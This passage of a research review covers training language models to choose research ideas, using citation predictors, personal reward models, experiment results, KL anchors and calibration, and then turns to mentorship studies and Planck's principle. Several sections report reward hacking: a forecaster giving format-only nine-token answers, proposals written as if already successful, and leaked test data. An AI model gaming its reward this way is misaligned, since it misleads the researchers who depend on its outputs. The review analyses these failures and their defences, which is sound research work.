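*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses a much larger record, with 720,341 pairs of papers in its revised version. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and a similar time, and one has at least eight more citations than the other and a lead of at least 30%. The model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, predicts which paper has more citations, and receives a reward of 1 when it is right. It was not trained to imitate experts before this training, which used a β of 0.03.

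The tests show each pair in both orders and count an answer only if the model is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter version:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
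| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. The peer-review test was fairly easy because it paired papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores. The gains remained when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist, so differences between authors don't explain them.

The biology result is less certain. The first version of *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, from March 2026, reported that training raised the biology score from 45.0% to 71.2%. The revised version reports almost the same final score but a much higher starting score, which cuts the gain from 26 points to about six. With only 160 pairs, even the smaller gain could be partly due to chance.

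A second model, Scientific Thinker, learned to propose follow-up ideas to highly cited papers. It wrote several ideas for each paper, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of its starting model, and a majority chose the trained model's 81.5% of the time.

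Much of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When an ordinary model with no citation training supplied the rewards, the idea generator still beat its starting model 73.0% of the time. For papers published after the training period, it won 83.0% of the time with the citation-trained reward model and 70.5% with the ordinary one. Against three stronger models, Scientific Thinker won 54.2% of comparisons on average, but those same models judged the comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, as was also true of Goel and colleagues' research plans.

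### Why citations lie between opinion and outcome

Citations carry more information about outcomes than an expert's choice of project does, because researchers cite work after seeing its results. A method that fails when others try it will probably attract fewer users and fewer citations. But citations also depend on what other researchers are working on. In the three-direction example, experts choose A 60% of the time and C 1% of the time. If researchers cited only work in their own direction, a paper on C would need citations from 60 times as large a share of the researchers in its direction to get as many citations as a paper on A. Matching papers by subfield reduces this bias between fields, but a direction that a subfield neglects will still look unimportant.

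Citations also arrive late, so a reward based on early ones would favour ideas that other researchers can use immediately.

Another problem is that Scientific Judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results, but is used to reward proposals, which have no results yet. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward by writing a proposal as if the work had already succeeded. Capping the reward wouldn't help, because every reward in this scheme is already between 0 and 1.

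### Whose judgment a model learns

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tried to learn the preferences of individual researchers. Two people with research experience at PhD level and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters. They then tested how often every reward model put pairs of ideas in the same order as each rater:

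| Rater being predicted | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77% | 76% | 77% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 91% | 92% | 72% | 60% |
| PhD 1 | 67% | 60% | 54% | 77% | 75% |
| PhD 2 | 62% | 53% | 46% | 75% | 80% |

The largest difference is between people and language models. A lab that used Haiku's ratings in place of PhD 2's would do no better than chance. The method may explain some of this gap, because the language models scored ideas on several qualities and their reward models also read a literature review, while the two people gave a single overall rating.

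The evidence for differences between the two people is weaker. The reward model trained on PhD 1's ratings predicted those ratings only two points better than the model trained on PhD 2's. Gu and colleagues also used the test ideas to decide when to stop training each reward model, which gives a small advantage to the model trained on the same person's ratings. Still, these results suggest that a reference policy trained on choices made by language models, or by a single researcher, may be far from what other experts would choose. A large β would then keep the policy being trained close to that reference.

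Gu and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter idea generator against each reward model. They used no imitation stage and no KL penalty, so other parts of the reward had to limit gaming:

- Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language, so that persuasive wording would earn nothing.
- A quality judge subtracted points for misrepresenting earlier work or presenting expected results as established, and for weak novelty, feasibility, significance or coherence.
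- Fixed rules subtracted points for excessive length and the wrong format.

The quality judge mattered more than the personal reward model. Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked the quality judge, and in 51 of 76 with a version that lacked the personal reward model. A reward for one rater's preferences apparently needs some other restraint, but Gu and colleagues didn't test whether a KL penalty could provide it.

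The two people compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. PhD 1 preferred the personalized idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30, and either result could be due to chance. The language models showed clearer preferences, choosing their own generators' ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons each. No human rater compared their own generator with one trained for somebody else, so the study doesn't show that personalization helped people.

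### Why disagreement with authors is not error

Trehan and Chopra tested eight models that they had not trained on researchers' choices. Each of their 80 questions described a recent machine-learning project and offered two next steps. The project's researchers had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The models answered every question twice, once with the options in each order.

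The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. They chose the alternative in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and changed their answer with the order for the rest. Across individual answers, they agreed with the authors 55% to 76% of the time. People in the human pilot agreed 61% of the time, but they saw only some of the pairs, so the results don't show whether models or people agree with the authors more.

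The alternative could be the better choice, because working researchers had also recommended it, though for a different project. Nobody carried out both options. Authors' recommendations may also reflect their skills, equipment or funding, information the models did not have. A future-work section may also list what the authors hope others will do rather than what they think is most valuable.

One question was about Si and colleagues' automated research system, in which training raised the average result but not the best one. Si and colleagues recommended improving the part that turns ideas into working code. GPT-OSS 120B gave the same answer, citing the system's trouble carrying out complex ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a direction that combined proposing ideas with checking them, citing the training objective as the main problem. Both answers are reasonable, and only experiments could show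 which is better.

High agreement isn't strong evidence of good judgment either. A simple program that always picked the option whose text was more similar to the project description would have matched the authors' choices in 80% of pairs, more than any of the models did. A model rewarded for agreement could learn the same shortcut and suggest unfamiliar ideas less often.

Trehan and Chopra also asked seven of the models to predict the authors' choice in cases where the model had chosen the alternative both times. The models predicted the alternative in 73% of these cases and the authors' direction in only 7%. This suggests that the models had usually mispredicted the authors' choice, rather than predicting it correctly and choosing differently. Such a misprediction is an error if the task is to imitate the authors, but it doesn't show that the alternative was worse.

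Matching a specific human idea is much harder without a list of options. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help models needed to arrive at the main ideas of 87 recent papers. A model asked multiple-choice questions and gave each possible answer a probability, and a second model that knew the idea picked the answers. Less probable answers counted as more help. The best single model needed a median of 69.9 bits of help, which implies that its chance of producing such an idea unaided is at least about 1 in 10²¹, though the true chance could be much higher.

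A system doesn't need to find the same idea researchers did, since many others may be just as good. A lab could learn more by running both options in a few cases where the model and the experts disagree, then rewarding whichever works better.

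## Models trained on the measured results of experiments

Four projects from 2026 trained models on measured results. Three trained models to propose experiments, and the average proposal improved in all three. The fourth trained models to predict which of two ideas had scored better. None of the four anchored its model to the choices of human experts, so they show what training on real results can achieve but not how strong such an anchor should be.

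The projects differ mainly in how they obtained their results. Si and colleagues ran every proposal, while Lu and colleagues reused proposals that already had scores. Lin and colleagues rewarded proposals for their predicted results and ran only a small share of them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used results from published leaderboards.

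| Project | Imitation first | Reward | Tie to the starting policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | None | Result of running each proposal | No KL penalty described | Average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on one task, but the best idea did not improve |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,000 proposals by AI agents | Recorded results of 1,500 proposals | Clipping around the imitation policy | Median score rose from 41 to 84, then 106 |
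| Lin and colleagues | None | Predicted gain, checked with real runs | No KL penalty | Mean gain rose from −7.94 to 17.06 on one group of tasks |
| Mule and colleagues | 170 written explanations | Whether the forecast was right | Very small KL penalty | 71.35% accuracy, against 77.10% for direct supervised prediction |

### Running every proposal

Si and colleagues built a system in which one language model proposes ideas, another turns them into code, and a computing cluster runs the experiments in parallel. They trained only the proposer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using GRPO.

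One task was to find better ways of training a small model on mathematics, with the model's accuracy as the reward. The other was to improve how well a small language model predicted text after 25 minutes of training, with 1 divided by its error as the reward. A proposal that failed to run received a reward of zero. Each round of the mathematics task tested 256 proposals. Each round of the text task tested 128 and used 1,024 GPUs at once.

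Average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the text task. The best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear improvement. On the text task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end: replacing one normalization method with another, and averaging the small model's weights over recent checkpoints.

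The reward explains much of this. On the text task, the unmodified code had an error of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea from a separate search reduced the error to 3.141, but this raises the reward to only 0.318. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn more on average than a change that always ran and left the error the same. The whole rise in average reward could have come from fewer failures. If every working proposal had only matched the unmodified code, an increase in the share that worked from 63% to 80% would have produced the same average rewards.

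A system that plays safe can miss the best ideas, as GPT-5's proposals for the text task in the separate search show. Proposals that only changed settings had an average error of 3.254, and the best reached 3.195. Those that changed the algorithm did worse on average, at 3.894, but the best reached 3.170. A lab could weaken the incentive to play safe by giving a failed run only slightly less reward than the unmodified code gets, but the proposer would then have less reason to avoid ideas that the code-writing model can't implement.

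Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

- They added earlier ideas and their results to the proposer's prompt. This brought no significant improvement in the early rounds.
- They rewarded longer output, because the proposer's reasoning had become much shorter during training. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They penalized proposals that shared many words with the previous round's. The proposals stayed varied, but their results were not much better than in the main run.

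They stopped these runs early, so the remedies might have worked with more training.

Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model would probably not have prevented the collapse either, because that model already proposed the two ideas 40% of the time. Raising their share to 93% adds only about 0.64 nats of divergence, if we count only whether a proposal used one of them. Starting from a better policy may not be enough either. In *REI* (2026), a study of recommender systems, training on the histories of code repositories gave the model a stronger starting point, but reinforcement learning still concentrated its proposals on a few kinds of method. The paper's explanation is that changing the loss formula can improve the current metric quickly, while a richer model of users' interests may bring a smaller gain at first and more later.

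Si and colleagues also had to protect the system from gaming. Future text had leaked during development, so they kept the evaluation settings fixed and wrote a scoring function that makes the small model predict one token at a time. On the mathematics task, they put the scoring code in a separate file that the code-writing model couldn't open or change. These changes block such leaks however unusual the proposal is, whereas an anchor would only have made them less likely.

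The separate search left the language models' weights unchanged. In each round, a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 combined ideas that had beaten the baseline and proposed new ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student entry in a Stanford course. On the text task, it cut the training time needed to reach a fixed error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took only 2.1. The search used stronger models than the reinforcement learning did, so their results don't show which method is better.

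### Imitation followed by recorded results

Lu and colleagues came closest to combining imitation of researchers with training on research results. They had AI agents turn 1,000 machine-learning papers into a collection of research problems for other systems, called Scientist World. For each paper, the agents reproduced the original method, wrote a problem statement that didn't reveal it, and kept half of the evaluation hidden. A new method scores 0 if it performs as well as the reproduced one. It scores 100 if it beats the reproduced method by the average absolute difference in performance between that method and those of a group of frontier models.

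They then trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to propose ideas:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned from 1,000 examples, each pairing a problem with an AI agent's reasoning and final idea.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model trained on 1,500 ideas that already had measured scores, comparing each idea with others for the same problem. For about half of them, the reward also subtracted the gap between an idea's visible and hidden test scores, so ideas that overfitted the visible tests earned less.

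The second stage is a form of offline learning, since the model ran no new experiments during training. To keep training stable, Lu and colleagues clipped the updates around the imitation policy. They measured changes from that policy in every round, rather than from the previous round's policy, so the clipping discouraged drift over successive rounds. The constraint on whole proposals was still loose because clipping limits each token separately. If 100 tokens each became 10% more likely, the full proposal would become about 14,000 times more likely.

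An earlier version without this limit collapsed. It weighted the usual imitation loss by how much better or worse each idea was than the others. Bad ideas had negative weights, so training could improve its objective indefinitely by pushing the probability of their tokens towards zero. Clipping removes that incentive. The collapse is good evidence that training on recorded failures needs some limit, but Lu and colleagues did not report results for different clipping limits.

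To test the result, the researchers took one idea from each of the three stages of training for each of ten new papers. The same frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, implemented all 30 ideas.

| Stage | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| After imitation | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 106.3 | 89.9 |

Both stages appear to have helped, but ten papers are too few to show how much each contributed. Imitation accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the median but less than a third of the rise in the mean. Scores also became more spread out, so training did not help equally on every paper. Lu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without imitation, or whether the trained model's ideas became less varied.

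The demonstrators were AI agents, so this experiment provides little evidence about the blind spots of human experts. On a ten-paper benchmark, frontier agents given only the problem beat the reproduced human method in 74% of attempts. Copying such agents is more like copying a stronger model than copying a human expert. Copying a stronger model also worked well for small models in DeepSeek's experiments on mathematics.

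### Forecasting which idea will win

A model can also learn from recorded results to judge ideas instead of proposing them. Mule and colleagues collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, most of them in language technology. Each example gives a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without their results, and the model predicts which method scored higher. As in the citation tests, an answer counts only if the model is right whichever method is shown first, so random guessing would score 25%.

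Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways. In direct supervised prediction, the model learned to give the correct answer with no explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It gained 3 points for a correct answer or lost 3 for a wrong one, and could gain or lose up to 1 more point for the format.

| Training | Main test | Test in other fields |
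|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 25.31% | 12.62% |
| Imitation of written explanations | 37.51% | 29.31% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.73% | 45.96% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 71.35% | 48.37% |
| Direct supervised prediction | **77.10%** | 45.67% |
| GPT-5, untrained on this task | 61.10% | 45.96% |

Reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking. Late in training, the model's answers grew very long and its reward dropped. It then settled on nine-token answers that followed the required format and gave a choice but no reasoning. The reward recovered because it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

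Mule and colleagues first tried to fix this by penalizing short answers and raising β from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The model then began repeating three or four sentences before each answer. Both values of β are tiny compared with the six-point difference between right and wrong answers, and the researchers changed the length penalty at the same time, so we can learn almost nothing about anchors from this result.

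The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on 170 explanations from papers that had themselves compared the two methods, before applying reinforcement learning. The model now kept writing coherent explanations, but its accuracy on the main test did not improve. With a different version of GRPO, the same fine-tuning led to superficial explanations, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date. The demonstrations therefore helped preserve readable reasoning, as in the experiments on mathematics, but did not guarantee it.

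Direct supervised prediction scored highest on the main test. Its labels were measured results, so it learned from outcomes, as reinforcement learning did, and its score is not evidence for imitating experts. Each question had only two possible answers, so telling a model that it chose wrongly also reveals the right answer, which leaves reinforcement learning little advantage. Reinforcement learning alone did better on an independent set of 1,750 pairs, scoring 65.94% against 63.43% for direct prediction.

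The forecasters may also be biased towards newer ideas. Direct prediction was right on 84.9% of pairs in which the newer idea had won, but on only 69.7% of pairs in which the older idea had won. Leaderboards mostly leave out failed ideas, and Mule and colleagues excluded pairs with very close scores, so choosing among a lab's untested proposals would probably be harder.

### Research world models

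A lab also needs to know how large a gain to expect and in which setting. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the measured gain from a proposed change. The paper calls such a model a research world model. Its weights stay fixed, and it learns from records of earlier experiments in its prompt.

The researchers used 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings, which had taken 171,862 GPU-hours to produce. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the results is exactly right and about 0 when the order is random. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, records from the other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

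The records mattered more than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models in one setting, the worst correlation with records (0.64) was higher than the best without them (0.62). Giving one model far more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but adding records without the extra reasoning raised it to 0.89.

The improved predictions also helped with choosing experiments. When a lab could run only three of 16 candidates, records from the same setting cut the average shortfall from the best candidate by 58%. In a longer test with 24 experiments, the records raised the best gain found by 15.8%.

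A language model can also make accurate predictions where old results don't apply. A simpler method, which averaged the results of similar past changes, predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help a small model named Nanochat. The change made Nanochat worse because its standard settings already used Muon. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without any records.

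### Training against a predictor

Using such predictions as a reward is riskier than using them to choose among existing candidates, because training searches for proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues built their method, LM2LM, to deal with this problem:

1. Run 100 varied experiments and put the results in the prompt of a fixed predictor, GPT-6 Sol.
2. Have a 27-billion-parameter model write groups of eight proposals for improving a small language model.
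3. Use the predictor's estimated gains as rewards for reinforcement learning.
4. At intervals, run about 30 of the current model's highest-rated proposals and add the results to the predictor's prompt.

Lin and colleagues repeated the last step three times by default, so training used 200 real experiments while the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals. They scaled each reward to the task and capped it, added a small bonus for kinds of change that were rare within a group, and ranked repeated proposals below all valid ones. They used neither a KL penalty nor an imitation stage.

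They tested the proposals by running them on ten held-out tasks. Some involved autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, and others involved diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps. Positive numbers in the table are improvements, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

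| Proposer | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −7.94 | −4.18 |
| Imitation of 300 recorded proposals | −12.19 | −3.09 |
| Imitation of the 114 that had helped | −22.95 | −3.72 |
| Starting model with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 4.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 4.94 |
| LM2LM | **17.06** | **7.10** |

Imitation's poor results don't show that imitating experts is a mistake, because Lin and colleagues chose the recorded proposals from a library to cover many kinds of change, and only 38% of them had helped. Imitation also teaches a model what to propose without teaching it when the proposal works. For example, one optimizer change improved nearly every held-out run on two families of models but made a third family much worse. The starting model did better when it could read the same records with their results, so the records contained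 useful information that imitation failed to teach.

About four-fifths of LM2LM's average gain on autoregressive tasks came from one family, Qwen3, which made up a fifth of the test situations. Without Qwen3, its average gain was 4.42, compared with at most 3.09 for the other methods. On Nanochat, its proposals made the models slightly worse on average. But some of what the proposer learned did carry over to a new family. When Lin and colleagues trained a new proposer with no Qwen3 data, it still gained 53.72 on Qwen3, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records.

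### How real runs kept the predictor accurate

Lin and colleagues call the last step of their loop on-policy calibration, because the tested proposals come from the current policy. To see what this step added, they trained another proposer against a predictor limited to its first 100 records. They measured how often each predictor correctly ranked two proposals for the same situation, which a random guess would do half the time.

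The fixed predictor was right 72% of the time early in training but only 37% after 128 steps, because the proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals the predictor misjudged. By then, most of the proposals reinforced because of its predictions were worse than their group's average. With calibration, accuracy after 128 steps was 61%. The new records made the difference. When Lin and colleagues rescored the calibrated system's step-96 proposals with only the first 100 records, accuracy fell from 61% to 46%.

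For example, the predictor forecast a benefit from changing the number of tokens in each Nanochat update, but the change was harmful. When the predictor stayed fixed, the share of training proposals with this change rose from about 30% to 79%. In the calibrated system, the first check ran seven proposals with this change, and five made the model worse. The predictor then began to penalize the change. Its share kept rising for a few steps, to 45%, and then fell to 8%.

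The choice of which proposals to run also mattered. These systems all used 200 real experiments:

| The second 100 experiments | Mean gain, autoregressive tasks |
|---|---|
| The policy's highest-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| More records from the original collection | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

Testing the highest-rated proposals focuses experiments on the errors that training is about to reinforce. Random testing found the harmful Nanochat change later and also produced a misleading success. In one run, replacing part of a model's attention mechanism happened to work well on its training task, and the predictor began to reward the change. The change then appeared in 53% of proposals for one held-out family, where it did harm on average. A lab that trains this way should repeat a surprising success in another setting before letting it affect the rewards.

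Adding 100 records from the original collection gave a result only 2.3 points below full calibration, so much of the gain came from starting with an accurate predictor. Calibration probably matters more in longer training, because the fixed predictor became less accurate over time.

### Calibration as an alternative to a KL anchor

A KL anchor and on-policy calibration both address the risk that a policy will shift towards proposals that its reward scores wrongly. The anchor penalizes the shift even if the proposals are good. Calibration allows the shift, then checks the proposals the policy now favours. If experts have overlooked a good direction, calibration can confirm that it works, and training can continue towards it.

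Calibration requires real experiments, but far fewer than running every proposal would. Lin and colleagues spent about $40,100 on experiments and predictions and $16,100 on reinforcement learning. They estimated that running every proposal would cost over $16 million. Anchoring a model to experts requires no additional experiments, and it can discourage a dangerous or very expensive proposal before anyone runs it.

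However, calibration corrects errors in the predictor but not in the metric. A predictor might at first underestimate the score of a proposal that leaks the test answers, but a real run would return the inflated score, and training on that score would lead the predictor to recommend the proposal. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by not letting proposals change the data, evaluation, model size or training budget. A lab that gives its system more freedom would need independent tests or some other protection.

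It could also combine the two methods by starting with a moderate anchor and weakening it for kinds of proposal whose predicted gains also appear in real runs. Lin and colleagues did not compare calibration with a KL penalty or try them together.

### The missing test of anchor strength

None of these studies reports training the same system several times with only β, the anchor strength, changed. Goel and colleagues only compared training with a KL penalty to training without one, on research plans that nobody carried out. The evidence on different values of β therefore still comes mostly from mathematics and other tasks with quick, automatic scoring.

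A direct test could combine existing methods. A lab would train a model on human research decisions, use it as the reference policy, and then apply LM2LM's training with β at zero and at four larger values. It would need to compare four things:

- real gains on new tasks,
- gains on independent tests that the reward doesn't use,
- the number of different kinds of experiment proposed, and
- the success rate of proposals that the human-trained model considered unlikely.

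At LM2LM's cost of about $56,000 per system, testing five values of β would cost about $280,000, or $840,000 with three runs of each. Sharing the first 100 experiments among all the systems would reduce the cost. The last measurement matters most for choosing β, because it would show how often moving away from expert opinion leads to a better experiment.

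## Observational studies of scientists: mentors, students and Planck's principle

Most scientists learn to choose problems by working under an experienced researcher, then by seeing which of their own projects succeed. This loosely resembles the combined recipe. The mentor's habits are the starting point, staying close to the mentor's work is something like an anchor, and the results of later projects are the reward. The most successful students seem to keep their mentors' standards but work on different topics, which suggests an anchor should be stronger on some parts of research judgment than on others.

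The comparison has serious limits. Students and mentors choose each other, so a great mentor's students may succeed because they were unusually able from the start. Students who later move away from a mentor's work may also differ in other ways from those who stay close to it. Most of these studies measure success by prizes, citations or the number of students a scientist trains. These measures partly reflect what other scientists already value, as citations do when they are used as a reward.

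### How Nobel laureates learned to choose problems

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman (1977), in *Scientific Elite*, followed the careers of American Nobel laureates who won between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Robert Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, used her interviews to describe how laureates learned research taste. Almost all of them stressed finding important problems as well as solving them, and they typically said they had learned to recognize such problems during their training. One recalled that an eminent chemist had taught him to look for important things instead of working on "endless detail". Another had learned that an unimportant experiment is at least as hard as an important one.

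Merton argues that great scientists passed on standards for significant research more than techniques or theories. These included standards for what to leave unpublished. The biologist Seymour Benzer said Max Delbrück saved him by asking Benzer's wife in a letter to tell him to stop writing so many papers.

Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked under other laureates when they were young. That pattern could come from selection as well as teaching. Zuckerman called the process "bilateral associative selection", in which masters and would-be apprentices pick each other (discussed in Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, *Social stratification in science*). The interviews also covered only laureates, so they can't show whether less successful students of the same mentors had learned the same lessons.

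### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. They studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize couldn't have chosen their mentor because of it, so they should have been similar in talent to the other mentors' students.

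The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After adjusting for other differences, such as the students' own citations and coauthors, Ma and colleagues put these ratios at 2.1 and 1.4. The adjustment could hide part of a mentor's influence, because good mentoring may bring more citations. But able students may have noticed a mentor's skill before any prize committee did, which would make the ratios too high.

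The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years, the future prizewinners' students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the others, but after that they moved ahead. A lab that judged the mentors by their students' first decade would have preferred the wrong mentors, and a research system rewarded for early citations could make the same mistake.

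Students were also more successful when their topics differed from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues give two different sizes for the second effect. Their regression table implies that the odds of winning a prize fall by about 24% for each additional tenth of a student's papers written with the mentor, while a number in their text implies a fall of about 14%.

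Their explanation is that students acquire tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together because it is hard to write down. It includes how to select problems and frame questions, and students can apply it to new topics. But the study did not measure this knowledge, and there are other explanations for the link between independence and success:

- **Short careers.** Someone who writes four papers with a mentor and then leaves research has written 100% of them with the mentor. Someone who goes on to write 76 more papers without the mentor has written only 5% with them.
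- **Credit.** Laureates told Zuckerman that the best-known author of a joint paper gets most of the credit. Students who keep publishing with a famous mentor may do equally good work and win fewer prizes for it.
- **Reverse causation.** Early success may bring the money and freedom to start a new topic.

### Which mentors, and how many

The same mentor can have quite different results at different times. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by how many students each mathematician trained, which correlated strongly with the number of papers published. For comparison, they built 1,000 artificial family trees that kept every mathematician's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had taught whom.

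| Mentor | Number of students their students trained, compared with chance |
|---|---|
| Trained fewer than 3 students | 37% more |
| Trained 10 or more, first third of career | 29% more |
| Trained 10 or more, last third of career | 31% fewer |

Malmgren told the McCormick School of Engineering that successful scientists oversee more people and so have less time for each student. The paper also proposes a selection effect, in which ambitious students seek out prolific mentors early in the mentors' careers. If the mentor's attention is the cause, the result is about how well students learn from a mentor and has little bearing on how closely they should follow one afterwards.

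Learning from several mentors may matter more for the choice of a reference policy. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. Their main conclusion was that combining the two mentors' ideas was important to the researchers' success. They also found that the postdoctoral mentor had more influence on that success than the graduate mentor.

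*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Those with several supervisors did better on average, but when the supervisors had different kinds of expertise, their students were more likely to train either many students of their own or none. A lab that can keep its best result and discard the rest might accept the higher risk of failure and imitate experts from different schools instead of one.

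*Mentorship, memory, and honor* (2026) reviews evidence on mentoring without adding new data. It describes the results from Ma and colleagues and a network analysis in which Nobel laureates had significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants, a pattern that selection could also explain.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck doubted that established scientists change their minds. He wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, rather than being convinced, and a new generation grows up familiar with it (quoted in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*). In another passage, he wrote that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul" (quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations Max Planck*).

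Planck described two processes. Older scientists stay attached to what they first learned, and younger ones start from something newer. In the combined recipe, the first resembles keeping the reference policy fixed, and the second resembles replacing it during training.

Planck's own career is a poor example of the first. Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals* recounts that he was 42 when new experimental results contradicted his equation for heat radiation. He quickly found another that fitted the data, although it was hard to reconcile with the physics he knew, and it became a foundation of quantum theory. The essay argues that quantum theory succeeded without its opponents having to die first.

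Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested Planck's principle in 1978 by examining whether older scientists were slower to accept Darwin's theory of evolution. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, cite that study and two later ones as finding little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. They suggest that scientists lose too much by ignoring a revolutionary theory once it has appeared, so resistance may matter more in ordinary research, where the evidence for a new approach is less decisive.

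### What happens to a field when its star dies

To test this, Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a computer program to identify 3,076 narrow subfields from the topics of the scientists' recent papers. They then compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died, and measured how publication changed after each death.

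Articles by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output changed little. The increase was largest among articles that later became highly cited:

| Citation rank among all articles from the same year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
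| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The last figure has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 61%, but the figures rise steadily down the table, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

The new authors were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions, but drew on more recent work and on ideas from elsewhere. The number of articles that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least some work from it did not increase. The newcomers seldom overturned earlier work.

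Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, and the estimate for older stars was small and uncertain. These results don't fit the simplest version of Planck's principle, in which old scientists' rigidity is the main obstacle and the deaths of the oldest stars should make the most difference.

### Why the newcomers had stayed away

Direct gatekeeping explains little of the rise in outsiders' articles after a star's death. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Articles by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only about 4% after the death of one with fewer.

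The star's collaborators may still have controlled access to the subfield. Among the more highly cited stars, the increase was 19% where collaborators held a smaller share of the subfield's NIH funding and 9% where they held a larger share. The increase was also smaller in subfields whose researchers shared a narrow set of ideas. These comparisons are correlational, and many of the differences could be due to chance.

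The deaths may also have freed grant money. NIH grants linked to collaborators' articles fell by 23%, and those linked to other scientists' articles rose by 12%. But the study counted a grant only if an article in the subfield acknowledged it, so we can't tell from these figures whether newcomers entered because money was available or received it because of their ideas.

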